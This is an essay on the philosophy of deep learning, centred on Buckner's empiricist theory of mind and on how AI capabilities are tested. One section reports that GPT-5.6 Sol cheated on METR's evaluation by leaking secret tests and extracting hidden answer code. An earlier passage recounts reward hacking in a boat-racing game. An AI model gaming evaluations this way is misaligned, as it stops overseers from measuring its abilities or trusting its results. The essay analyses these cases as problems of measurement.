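Some tests demand a skill beyond the one they are meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. A researcher can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, or can skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. If the model gives the first sentence a higher probability, it has tracked the agreement between subject and verb. Hu and Frank found that comparing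 probabilities often gave better results than asking the question, and Mitchell notes that the models affected were relatively small. Answering a question about grammar requires more than following the grammar, just as most children say "has" correctly for years before they could pass a test on verbs.

Andrew Lampinen found a similar problem in a comparison of models with people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had tested both on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds bark", where the reader has to match each verb with a distant subject. People did better, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught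 the models something new, but practice may have done the same for the people, so the original comparison had not shown that people are better at nested grammar.

A model may also lack the computation it needs. A transformer that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount of processing, which is too little for many problems that require a series of steps. Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model can build on them. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can do more processing without writing anything, by passing its internal state repeatedly through the same layers. They gave it a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more passes it favoured "glow sticks". The weights were the same throughout,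 so the early answer did not show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

Finally, one process in a network can interfere with another. The small transformer that learned clock arithmetic still made mistakes while it was also using memorised answers. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that even a fully trained network can contain several methods for the same task, so a poor method may spoil the results of a good one.

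Somebody determined to believe in a model's abilities could blame every failure on an auxiliary factor. That explanation is credible only if performance recovers when the factor is removed, or if researchers can find the interference inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside, but they warn that researchers can also find a suggestive pattern there that contributes little to what the network does. An adjustment also must not do part of the task for the model, and Hu and Frank's method is convincing partly because it gives the model no help.

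The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that if a model matches human performance by a different method, that method must lack generality. Their counterexample is the general method of addition that no human uses. Both biases are forms of anthropocentric bias, which means unjustifiably holding systems to human standards or denying them a capacity because they are unlike us.

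### A dispute about the alphabet

One argument about analogies shows how difficult these judgements are in practice. If abc changes to abd, most people say that ijkl should change to ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 problems of this kind and three other kinds of analogy problem. Mitchell reports that the model was more accurate than people on three of the four sets and nearly as accurate on the other. This was good evidence that GPT-3 could solve such problems without special training, but weaker evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy, because the ordinary alphabet appears many times in the text that GPT-3 learned from, and perhaps similar puzzles do too.

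Martha Lewis and Mitchell therefore changed the alphabet. Suppose m and s swap places, so the letter after l is now s. The answer to the puzzle becomes ijks, and anyone who relies on the ordinary alphabet will get it wrong. Lewis and Mitchell tried alphabets with some letters reordered and alphabets made of symbols such as % and &. People solved these problems about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. So the models' success had depended on something people didn't need. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy.

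Webb and his colleagues replied that the new problems also require counting. In some of them the last letter moves two places, as when abc changes to abe. To apply that change in an unfamiliar alphabet, the solver has to find each letter's position and count from there, and language models were bad at counting unless they could use a tool, such as one that runs Python code. If so, the models might have identified the analogy correctly and then miscounted. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. They add that people also have to count, but find it easy because they can look back at the new alphabet as they go.

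The reply shows that the models' failure, like Hans's success, has two possible explanations, but it does not show that the models can reason by analogy. If counting was the obstacle, a model that can use a program to count should perform well again on the altered alphabets, though it would still have to work out what to count. If it does not, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more plausible. They also altered the original study's number puzzles and its analogies between stories, and in most cases the models' performance again fell more than people's. Counting cannot explain all of these results, because seeing that two stories have the same plot does not require counting letters.

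### Right grids and wrong rules

In her lecture Mitchell drew six principles from research on infants and animals:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. (A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is terrified.)
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Invent new variations of the test, to see whether the success is robust.
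4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Consider whether performance and competence have come apart.
6. Analyse the errors, and welcome negative results.

The last of these can be informative. For example, one group found that GPT-4 made more mistakes on a task when the right answer was an unusual string of words than when it was a common one, although the two versions were equivalent. This looks like an effect of its training to predict text.

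Mitchell's group applied several of the principles to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only basic concepts, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 87.5% of one set, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

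Mitchell and her colleagues used a simpler collection, ConceptARC, in which each puzzle is based on a single concept, such as "inside" or "horizontal". They gave it to people, to o3 and to two other reasoning models, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other rules either did not fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended concept. The models received the grids as arrays of digits that stood for colours, such as 8 for light blue. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Google's Gemini based its rule on the digits' numerical properties.

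I don't think it is chauvinism to hold this against Gemini, because the objection doesn't depend on how people think. The choice of digits was arbitrary. A rule that depends on light blue being 8 would fail if light blue became 3, though the puzzle would be the same. So this rule lacks generality, whereas an unusual rule about shapes might not. The 70% figure depends on the models having used the rules they stated. Mitchell's evidence that they did is that the rules almost always described the grids the models went on to produce, even when both rule and grid were wrong.

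The same study found errors in the opposite direction when the models received the puzzles as pictures. They did badly, but they sometimes gave the intended rule and then failed to apply it, for example because they got the size of the grid wrong. Counting only correct grids would therefore have given the models too much credit with digits and too little with pictures.

ARC's designers have since released harder versions. A model's score on any of them may depend partly on its harness. Suppose a model solved just over half of the puzzles with a standard harness, and nearly all of them with one that managed the model's context. One could say the standard harness imposed an auxiliary demand, or that the other harness supplied part of the ability. We couldn't tell from either score what rules the model was following.

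### Flattering ourselves

Researchers can also misjudge the human side of a comparison. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" for a two-part bias. The first part is defining a capacity by the way humans exercise it, and the second is exaggerating how well they do so. The first part alone would lead someone to conclude that bats make no mental maps because they do not navigate by sight. The second comes from trusting introspection and flattering traditions about human reason. Buckner thinks it explains why some researchers saw nothing wrong with testing children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, since they assumed that human performance could not depend on such comforts.

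Buckner finds the same bias in several common criticisms of deep learning. One is that networks need too much data. A standard collection for training image networks contains 14 million pictures, while a child seems to learn what a toy looks like from playing with it once. He replies that ten minutes with a toy provides many examples. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve distinct images per second, which makes at least 6,000 views of the toy from different angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and can recombine them. Recordings from sleeping rats show brain activity matching maze routes they never took. So he thinks tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count.

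This reply works well for toys but less well in some other cases. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Buckner says its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Sedol would have had to replay each game 2,000 times in his head to match AlphaGo's total. Buckner also sets aside language, where the gap between the data that models and children receive is especially hard to explain away. His argument shows that people have counted human experience carelessly, but it does not show that a careful count would make the totals equal.

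Another criticism is that networks are inscrutable. Buckner answers that people are too, and that they don't notice because they so readily invent reasons for what they do. In some patients, surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. If experimenters show the word "walk" only to the right half, the patient may get up and walk. When asked why, the patient answers using the left half, which controls most speech but wasn't shown the word, and may say something like "I wanted to get a Coke". Healthy people also invent reasons. When experimenters ask them to choose between options and then secretly hand them the one they rejected, most will explain why they chose it.

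Buckner therefore separates what caused a decision from what would justify it. People are good at producing justifications, but these often fail to mention the causes. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks inscrutability shows that networks do not think as we do, but it does not help a patient who needs a reliable explanation of why a network diagnosed cancer. Networks do have one advantage here, because researchers can record and alter every number in them and cannot do the equivalent with a brain.

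Critics also say that networks trained by reinforcement learning find ways to collect rewards without learning the task. In a boat-racing game, a network from OpenAI learned to circle endlessly picking up bonuses, which scored more than finishing the race. Buckner points out that people do this too. Some players of Fallout 4 have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player, because each one earns a few points. We conclude that the designers made a mistake, which they then fix, rather than that the players are too stupid to understand the game. He adds that people outside games chase credit scores, university rankings and likes on social media, and neglect what these numbers were supposed to measure.

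### A test that the model cheated on

A recent case makes that last reply harder to apply. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the set has over a hundred tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses them to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

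GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of its abilities depends enormously on what one does with these attempts:

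| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It judged from other test results, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

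Buckner is right that cheating does not show stupidity, since it takes skill to smuggle code past a test. But it also does not show that the model could have done the task honestly. Imagine a pupil who finds the answers to a mathematics exam in the teacher's desk. If the teacher gives her no marks, he may underestimate her, and if he gives her full marks, he learns nothing about her mathematics. He could ignore the questions she looked up, but if those were the difficult ones, only the least informative questions remain. METR had this problem when excluding the cheating left it with no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks.

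Buckner's remedy of repairing the environment is sensible here, and METR agrees that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats. However, the comparison with Fallout players is imperfect, because the players break no rules, whereas some of what METR counts as cheating is against the instructions. A model's willingness to break instructions is worth knowing about, but it is a behavioural tendency rather than a measure of how well the model can program.

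Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea about human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Mary can swim even while she is asleep, because she would succeed if she got into the water and tried. "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses. "Tried" is in quotation marks because a model need not have intentions like ours, so testers need some substitute, such as instructions or examples that direct the model at the task. Lampinen's worked examples can be understood as such a substitute.

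On this account, a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated is weak evidence about whether it can do the task, because it was not trying to do that task in the required sense. Although this seems to favour leaving those runs out, doing so would make the model look more capable than it is if it cheated precisely where it could not succeed honestly. Its capability, on this account, depends on what would have happened if it had tried to do those tasks, and the only good way to find out is to close the loopholes and run them again.

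The account leaves open how much help a model may have while it tries. Mary can swim, though perhaps not in a winter coat. We normally know which conditions such a claim assumes, but with a network we often don't. It may be able to solve a letter puzzle with a program that counts, a logic problem with ten thousand words of working, or an ARC puzzle with one harness and not another. Saying only that it "can" do these things leaves out the conditions, which may change the answer.

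## The mind as a set of general-purpose faculties

Buckner believes that a rational mind consists of several general-purpose faculties, such as memory and attention, which work together on whatever the senses supply. He calls this the "new empiricist DoGMA", short for domain-general modular architecture. He chose the acronym partly as a warning that supporters of the theory must give it up if the evidence goes against it. He offers it both as a theory of how people and many animals think and as advice to engineers, whom he urges to build a partly independent network for each faculty and connect these networks.

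A faculty is domain-general if it can work on many kinds of input. For example, a memory that can store any experience is domain-general. If an animal were born with a detector that responded only to flies and did nothing except make the animal's tongue dart out, that detector would be domain-specific.

### What a mind starts with

Philosophers have argued since Plato about how much of our knowledge is innate, meaning not learned. Hardly anyone now takes either extreme position. A mind must start with some structure to learn anything, and most nativists agree that people learn a great deal from experience. Following the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, Buckner takes the dispute to be about what kind of structure a mind needs. Nativists think that learning requires many innate concepts or special-purpose systems, while empiricists think it requires few or none because a small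 number of general-purpose faculties are enough for learning.

Nativists differ widely among themselves. Fodor once held that nearly all simple concepts are innate, even the concept of a carburettor, though he meant only that the mind starts with blank labels to which experience later attaches information. Laurence and Margolis suggest special systems for things like tools, disease and kinship. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey posit only "core knowledge", a handful of very general concepts such as object, agent and number. A radical reading of *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, lies at the opposite end from Fodor. On this reading, a machine needs only general learning methods, with enough data and computing power. Buckner is much closer to this end than to Fodor's, but he thinks that a mind needs several different faculties.

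Buckner starts from what philosophers call David Hume's Copy Principle, that "all our simple ideas in their first appearance are deriv'd from simple impressions". Impressions here are sensations. Taken literally, the principle means that every simple concept copies some sensation, but it is hard to say which sensation the concept of number copies. He therefore replaces it with a Transformation Principle, that simple concepts first arise through "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions".

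In an image network, for example, the layers apply the same kind of transformation whether the pictures show cats or cars. After training, some parts of the network may respond only to faces. The principle allows this because the network did not start with that specialization. But it rules out an innate concept of a face, or an innate operation that works only on faces.

Buckner calls the parts of his architecture modules, but he requires much less of a module than Fodor did. Two lines of equal length can look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor took such illusions to show that a perceptual module can't use what the rest of the mind knows. He also thought each module typically deals with one subject matter. Buckner's modules need not have either feature. Each performs its own kind of operation,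 exchanges more information internally than with other modules, and has a fixed wiring plan. Modules may share components in the brain, and two faculties may even turn out to be one, as some philosophers think memory and imagination are. This flexibility makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute.

### AlphaZero's slate

In 2017 Google DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games to study. Its designers said that it started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the slate had a great deal written on it. He expresses the issue in a formula:

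cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. On a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be as small as possible, though *a* cannot be zero. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may expect 16, because each number doubles the one before, or 14, because the gaps grow by two. Both answers fit the numbers, so a learner needs some tendency to prefer one kind of generalisation to another. Computer scientists call this tendency an inductive bias.

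The largest thing on AlphaZero's slate was a search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move the program explores possible continuations of the game. At every step of an exploration, it follows the move for which this total is highest:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result that the move has led to so far in the search, and P is how promising the network rated it before the search. N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried this move there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for promising moves that the search has hardly tried, so the program doesn't settle too early on a familiar one. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, which updates the averages for all the moves that led there. After several hundred explorations, the program favors the moves it has tried most. Training then teaches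 the network to predict the outcome of the search and the winner of the game.

Marcus rightly points out that programmers wrote this procedure and the network did not learn it. But the formula has no terms for stones or a board, and the same procedure worked for chess. Buckner therefore thinks an empiricist can accept it as innate, provided it applies equally well to a wide range of other problems. He is more suspicious of the parts of the network that the designers tuned to Go.

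Other built-in knowledge is plainly domain-specific, and empiricism would be false if babies were born with knowledge of this kind. The programmers supplied the rules of each game. They also used the fact that a Go position remains equivalent when the board is rotated, and left this out of the chess version, where it does not hold.

Marcus thinks AlphaZero shows the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with". He compares it with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from the pixels and the score, without any rules or tree search. He suspects that this system would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaZero succeeded partly because it had more innate structure. His suspicion is plausible, though he has no test to support it. DeepMind's later program MuZero suggests which additions mattered. It kept the general-purpose tree search but learned for itself how each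 game works, and it matched AlphaZero at all three board games. So the program did not need built-in rules, at least given enough practice.

Marcus raised a similar objection to convolutional networks. Their designers build in the assumption that a feature is worth detecting wherever it occurs in a picture. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, described this as "a priori knowledge of the task". Buckner replies that the assumption is far weaker than the geometry that Descartes and Leibniz thought innate, and that it applies to more than space. For example, a filter that detects a rising tone can do so at any point in a recording. This is a fair reply, but it makes empiricism a matter of degree. Tree search suits problems with definite moves and outcomes but doesn't help with recognising a friend. Whether tree search is therefore general or special depends on how one counts domains, and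 there is no agreed way to count them.

### The case for innate concepts

Marcus argues that people and other animals are born with a good deal of mental structure, and that machines may need some built in too to match human intelligence. He notes that newborn chicks seem to recognise faces. In a 2017 experiment, human foetuses late in pregnancy distinguished face-like patterns from the same patterns upside down. Deaf children have invented languages with no model to copy. Marcus also cites Spelke's argument that it is hard to see how infants could acquire a concept as abstract as "object" merely by associating sensations.

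Buckner answers that much of the evidence about infants is disputed. He mentions several well-known findings that other laboratories failed to replicate, including infants' preference for helpful puppets. He also cites the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argues that genes are more likely to specify general patterns of wiring than particular pieces of knowledge. And Spelke argues against simple association, which is a much weaker way of learning than a deep network's.

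But the finding about foetuses, if it holds up, is awkward for Buckner. An empiricist may well be right to say that foetuses have no concept of a face, only a tendency to turn towards certain patterns, which will later give them many faces to learn from. However, the tendency would still respond to one kind of thing, and faces are one of Buckner's own examples of what the mind's initial operations should not be specially adapted to. He could allow a few such biases without conceding that anyone is born with the concept of an object, but he would then be making exceptions to the ban on domain-specific equipment.

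In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines will not learn as people do without "start-up software" that includes parts of core knowledge. Buckner notes that they leave open whether this software is innate or learned very early, so their claim does not strictly contradict his. A group at DeepMind replied that machines should acquire such knowledge for themselves, helped by their overall design and learning methods rather than by concepts that engineers program by hand.

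Chollet also appeals to core knowledge, from which he took the basic concepts behind the ARC puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved most of one set of these puzzles although, as far as we know, nobody had programmed the concept of an object into it. This is evidence that a network can do well on such tests without innate concepts, but it doesn't vindicate the Transformation Principle. The people who wrote the text in o3's training data already had the concepts, so o3 did not have to extract them from anything like raw sensation. Mitchell's group also found that such models sometimes rely on accidental features of the digits, so it is unclear how often they use the intended concepts.

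### Did Hume cheat?

Hume often explains thoughts by appealing to an innate faculty of imagination. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused him of "cheating". They took him to be an associationist, someone who explains all thought by links between ideas that have occurred together, and they thought an associationist had no right to appeal to such a faculty.

Buckner replies that Hume's critics hold him to a commitment he never made. The Copy Principle is about the origin of ideas, not faculties, and when Locke compared the mind to blank paper, he likewise meant only that it starts without ideas. This is a convincing reading of Locke and Hume, and it shows that their view is consistent.

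Empiricists who say that we combine ideas because we have an imagination may not have explained anything. Their explanation may be no better than that of the doctor in one of Molière's plays, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Cameron Buckner takes this worry seriously in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* (2022). He says that Hume admitted having no idea how the imagination works, and that critics accused empiricists of appealing to magic. Buckner thinks deep learning can remove the magic, because engineers can now build a network that performs such an operation and examine how it does so. This shows that a physical system can do what Hume described, but not that our brains do it in the same way.

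### From a network to a brain

Buckner draws on several philosophical accounts of how we could learn about people from a network, even though it lacks a body, a childhood and most of the brain's chemistry.

Catherine Stinson thinks we can draw inferences about people from a network only if it shares a "generic mechanism" with the brain, an abstract structure defined by types of parts and the connections between them. Suppose the visual system and a network both combine many detectors for small features into detectors for larger ones. If this structure produces an illusion in the network, we have some reason to expect the same illusion in people, but not if the illusion comes from how the network stores colours. Stinson adds that similar behaviour is not enough to justify the inference, since two systems can behave alike for different reasons.

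Lisa Miracchi asks for three linked models. To study memory, researchers would need an "agent model" of what remembering is, which may mention consciousness, and a "basis model" of the network in computational or physical terms. They would also need a "generative model" to explain how changes in the basis model make a difference to the agent model. If they enlarged the network's memory store, for example, they should be able to tell from the generative model what difference a corresponding change in the brain would make to what a person remembers.

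Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins also use three parts: a model of the brain, a model of the network and a mapping between them. The mapping must let researchers predict, from a change in one system, the effect of the corresponding change in the other. They note that no two human brains are identical neuron by neuron, so we need such a mapping even to apply findings from one person to another. It would be unfair to require a closer correspondence between a network and a brain than between two brains.

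In practice, many researchers rely on something simpler. They show the same pictures to a network and to people in a brain scanner, and check whether pictures that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. If the match is good, they often conclude that the network works as the brain does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstruct the argument like this:

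- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
- This model correlates with such data.
- Therefore, it does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think that nobody really believes its first premise. Anyone who did would also have to accept the reverse argument. A network may label a panda as a gibbon after an imperceptible change to the photograph. In this respect it does not do what humans do, so, by the first premise, it should not correlate with human data. Researchers do not draw that conclusion, and instead say that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism.

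A more credible premise runs in the other direction: if a network shares the brain's mechanism, it will match the data. But it would be a fallacy to infer from this premise and a good match that the mechanism is the same, because different mechanisms can produce the same results. A match can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how surprising the match would otherwise be:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match with a shared mechanism ÷ chance of a match without one)

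Suppose 90% of networks with the brain's mechanism would match the scans, as would 80% of networks without it. If the odds of a shared mechanism were even beforehand, a match raises them only to 9 to 8. Researchers would learn more from a result that other mechanisms would be unlikely to produce, such as a correct prediction of how a brain injury affects vision.

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, extend the criticism to similarities of structure. They compare neuroscientists with the Europeans who tried to make Chinese porcelain out of glass, soapstone or animal bones. Looking for something with the same properties is a sensible way to copy a substance. But they think anyone who regards the mind as a computer should not study it this way, because very different machines can run the same program. Their conclusion is too strict if it excludes all evidence from structure,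 because such evidence can help someone work out the rules of an unfamiliar system, as in McGrath and Russin's comparison with chess.

This does not refute Stinson, who agrees that matching behaviour is insufficient, but it shows that Buckner's bolder claim, that networks reveal how people actually think, still needs much more support. Buckner concedes that the link between network and mind, the third part of the accounts by Miracchi and by Cao and Yamins, is still largely unknown. His more modest claim, the proof of concept, does not depend on that link.

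### Writing the theory down

Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, admire the book's account of what philosophers can learn from deep learning, but they complain that Buckner never states his theory precisely enough to test. He criticises Marcus's formula as unfair to empiricists without offering a replacement. One could adapt it for him by setting innate knowledge to zero and splitting the algorithms into separate faculties:

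cognition = f(a₁, a₂, … aₙ, c, r, e)

Each numbered *a* is a faculty, and *c* is whatever coordinates them. Buckner does not say how many faculties there are, what each one passes to the others or how *c* works, so a critic can't tell which results would count against him.

Rushing and Herrmann also doubt that engineers will learn much from the history of philosophy. Buckner praises Ibn Sina for describing memory as processing information in stages, but Rushing and Herrmann think engineers already know this is a good idea. Buckner's proposal to base machine morality on Sophie de Grouchy's account of sympathy is newer, but they find it too sketchy to use. Their point about engineers is probably fair, though it does not count against the theory. If engineers arrived at something like Hume's faculties without reading Hume, that is mild evidence that the faculties are useful.

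### One network with many abilities

The most serious challenge to Buckner comes from the success of large transformers. GPT-3 is a stack of nearly identical layers, which its designers trained together to predict text. Nobody gave it separate parts for remembering and imagining, yet it could translate, write stories and do some arithmetic. Larger models of the same general design did better. This gives nativists little support, because nobody gave GPT-3 innate concepts either. GPT-3's success suggests that Sutton's end of the spectrum may be right and that, in the adapted formula, *n* could be as low as one.

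Buckner can reply that transformers contain one designed faculty, since he counts their attention layers as an attempt to model attention. But he still needs to say where the others are.

General-purpose faculties might develop during training. A team at the AI company Anthropic studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that draw information from earlier in the text. Some of them, which the team called "induction heads", complete repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Higgins" and the latest word is "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Higgins". Buckner quotes the team's finding that these heads also work when the earlier pattern is only similar to the current one, which may help with tasks such as translation.

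An induction head performs a distinctive operation on any subject, so it resembles a very small module that nobody designed. But it is much less than a memory, and it could equally well contribute to several faculties. Studies of brain injury suggest a better test. Some people with amnesia can hardly form new memories but still speak normally, while some people with damage elsewhere lose much of their speech but not their memory. Researchers could likewise disable one group of units in a network and see whether the network stops recalling earlier information on every subject while its grammar remains intact. They could then look for another group whose loss damages grammar but not recall. If disabling units always made the network a little worse at everything, or only made it forget a single subject such as chess, there would be no reason to describe it in terms of faculties.

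A finding that ordinary training produces the faculties would only partly support Buckner. He would be right about what a rational mind is like, but engineers wouldn't need to design a module for each faculty.

He might also point to the harness that engineers now usually build around a language model, whose tools and stored notes suggest that the network alone lacked something. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing such a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, and observe that the brain has modules too. They admit that this has odd consequences. It is a little like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator. And if a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory.

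The added parts support the idea that a capable system needs somewhere to keep information. They provide less support for Buckner's architecture, in which every module is a network. A file of notes does not learn or transform anything, and in many systems the language model controls what goes into the file and when it is read, so a single network still does most of the processing.

A single network may also make coordination easier. Buckner expects faculties to compete for shared resources as engineers add more of them, which he calls the Control Problem. Suppose a nursing robot's memory store lists the pills as being in the second drawer, its camera shows that the drawer is empty, and its planner has already started on the next patient. The robot needs a way to determine which of them to rely on. Buckner thinks evolution solved such problems over millions of years. In 2023 he knew of no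 system built from deep networks that had a part for every faculty on his list. Training a single network adjusts all its weights together, so if parts of it become specialised, training can also shape when one part overrides another. Engineers who connect separately built modules must design this coordination or train it afterwards.

The theory is more plausible as an account of people than as advice to engineers. GPT-3 was trained on far more words than any child hears, so its success doesn't show that a child could learn as much without separate faculties. A separate network for each faculty might make machine learning more efficient, but large transformers have acquired a wide range of abilities without that division.

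### Lists of human abilities

Researchers who want to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) also need a list of human cognitive abilities, because AGI is roughly a machine that can match the whole range of them. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a definition of AGI based on psychometrics, the statistical study of mental tests. Psychometricians give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who know many words also tend to understand difficult passages, vocabulary and reading tests may measure one underlying ability.

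This method shows how people differ from one another, which may not reveal how their minds work. Legs are essential for running, but almost all runners have two, so the number of legs explains little about why some run faster than others. Similarly, a faculty that everyone has to the same degree would not appear in the statistics. Networks may also differ from one another in other ways than people do, so test scores that correlate in people might not correlate in machines.

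Burnell and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, also draw on experiments and brain research. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Much of this list overlaps with Buckner's, but it has no separate entry for imagination, and they mention mental images only briefly, under the generation of thoughts.

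The two lists also serve different purposes. Buckner's faculties are parts of a mind with their own ways of working, whereas Burnell and colleagues say that theirs describe what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They propose testing each faculty with tasks that were not in the system's training data, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile might show that the system does better than 80% of people at reasoning but only 30% at learning.

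The profiles in their paper are of imaginary systems, because good tests do not yet exist for several of the faculties, including attention and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly announced a public competition to create such tests in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (March 2026). Better tests would let researchers compare systems more fairly, but they would not by themselves settle the dispute about architecture. In principle, a single transformer or a system of ten connected modules could outperform almost all people on all ten faculties. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to disable parts of each system and see which scores fell.

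## Perception

A street lamp with a light sensor detects when it gets dark, but few people would say that it sees. Perception must therefore involve more than sensitivity to light. Philosophers have proposed several further criteria: abstraction, the ability to track stable features of the world, the format of perceptual states, and active exploration by a body. Deep-learning networks do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

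### Locke's triangle

Every triangle a child sees has a particular size and angles, yet she learns to recognise triangles unlike any of them. Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor right-angled nor of any other specific kind, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this in 1710, asking how two children could chat about their sugar-plums if they first had to tack together "numberless inconsistencies". He held that we think about triangles in general by letting a particular one stand for the rest and ignoring its size and angles.

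Berkeley avoids the contradiction, but he doesn't explain how we know which features to ignore. Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that convolutional networks suggest an explanation, which also makes sense of Locke. We can treat each picture as a point in a space, with similar pictures close together. If we compare only the brightness of the pixels, a cat seen from the front may be closer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. Each layer of the network moves the points, and training adjusts these moves until pictures of cats lie close together. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo and colleagues compare the brain's task to unfolding sheets of paper that have been crumpled into one ball.

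On this account, a general idea is a region of the space. The region can include both equilateral and right-angled triangles without contradiction, because different points in it represent different triangles. Buckner suggests that Locke was struggling to express a theory that needed mathematics not yet developed in his century.

### How a network ignores position

Buckner calls this process "transformational abstraction". Convolutional networks carry it out by repeating three operations. Convolution slides a small filter across the picture and calculates a number at each position. Rectification turns negative numbers into zero. Pooling then keeps only the largest number in each neighbourhood.

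Suppose that a strip of a picture has the brightness values 0 0 1 1 0 0, which is a bright bar on a dark background. The filter (−1, 1) subtracts each value from the one to its right. It therefore gives 1 where dark changes to bright, −1 where bright changes to dark, and 0 where nothing changes. Pooling takes the larger number in each successive pair:

| Position of the bar | Brightness | After the filter | After rectification | First two pooled values |
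|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 −1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1, 0 |
| One step left | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 −1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1, 0 |
| One step right | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 −1 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0, 1 |

Moving the bar to the left leaves the pooled values unchanged, because the edge stays within the same pair. Moving it to the right changes them, because the edge crosses into the next pair. So the network tolerates some shifts in position but not others. This tolerance grows over several layers, as each one pools results that already cover a wider area. Buckner takes pooling to be the "leaving out" of irrelevant detail that the classical empiricists needed but could not explain.

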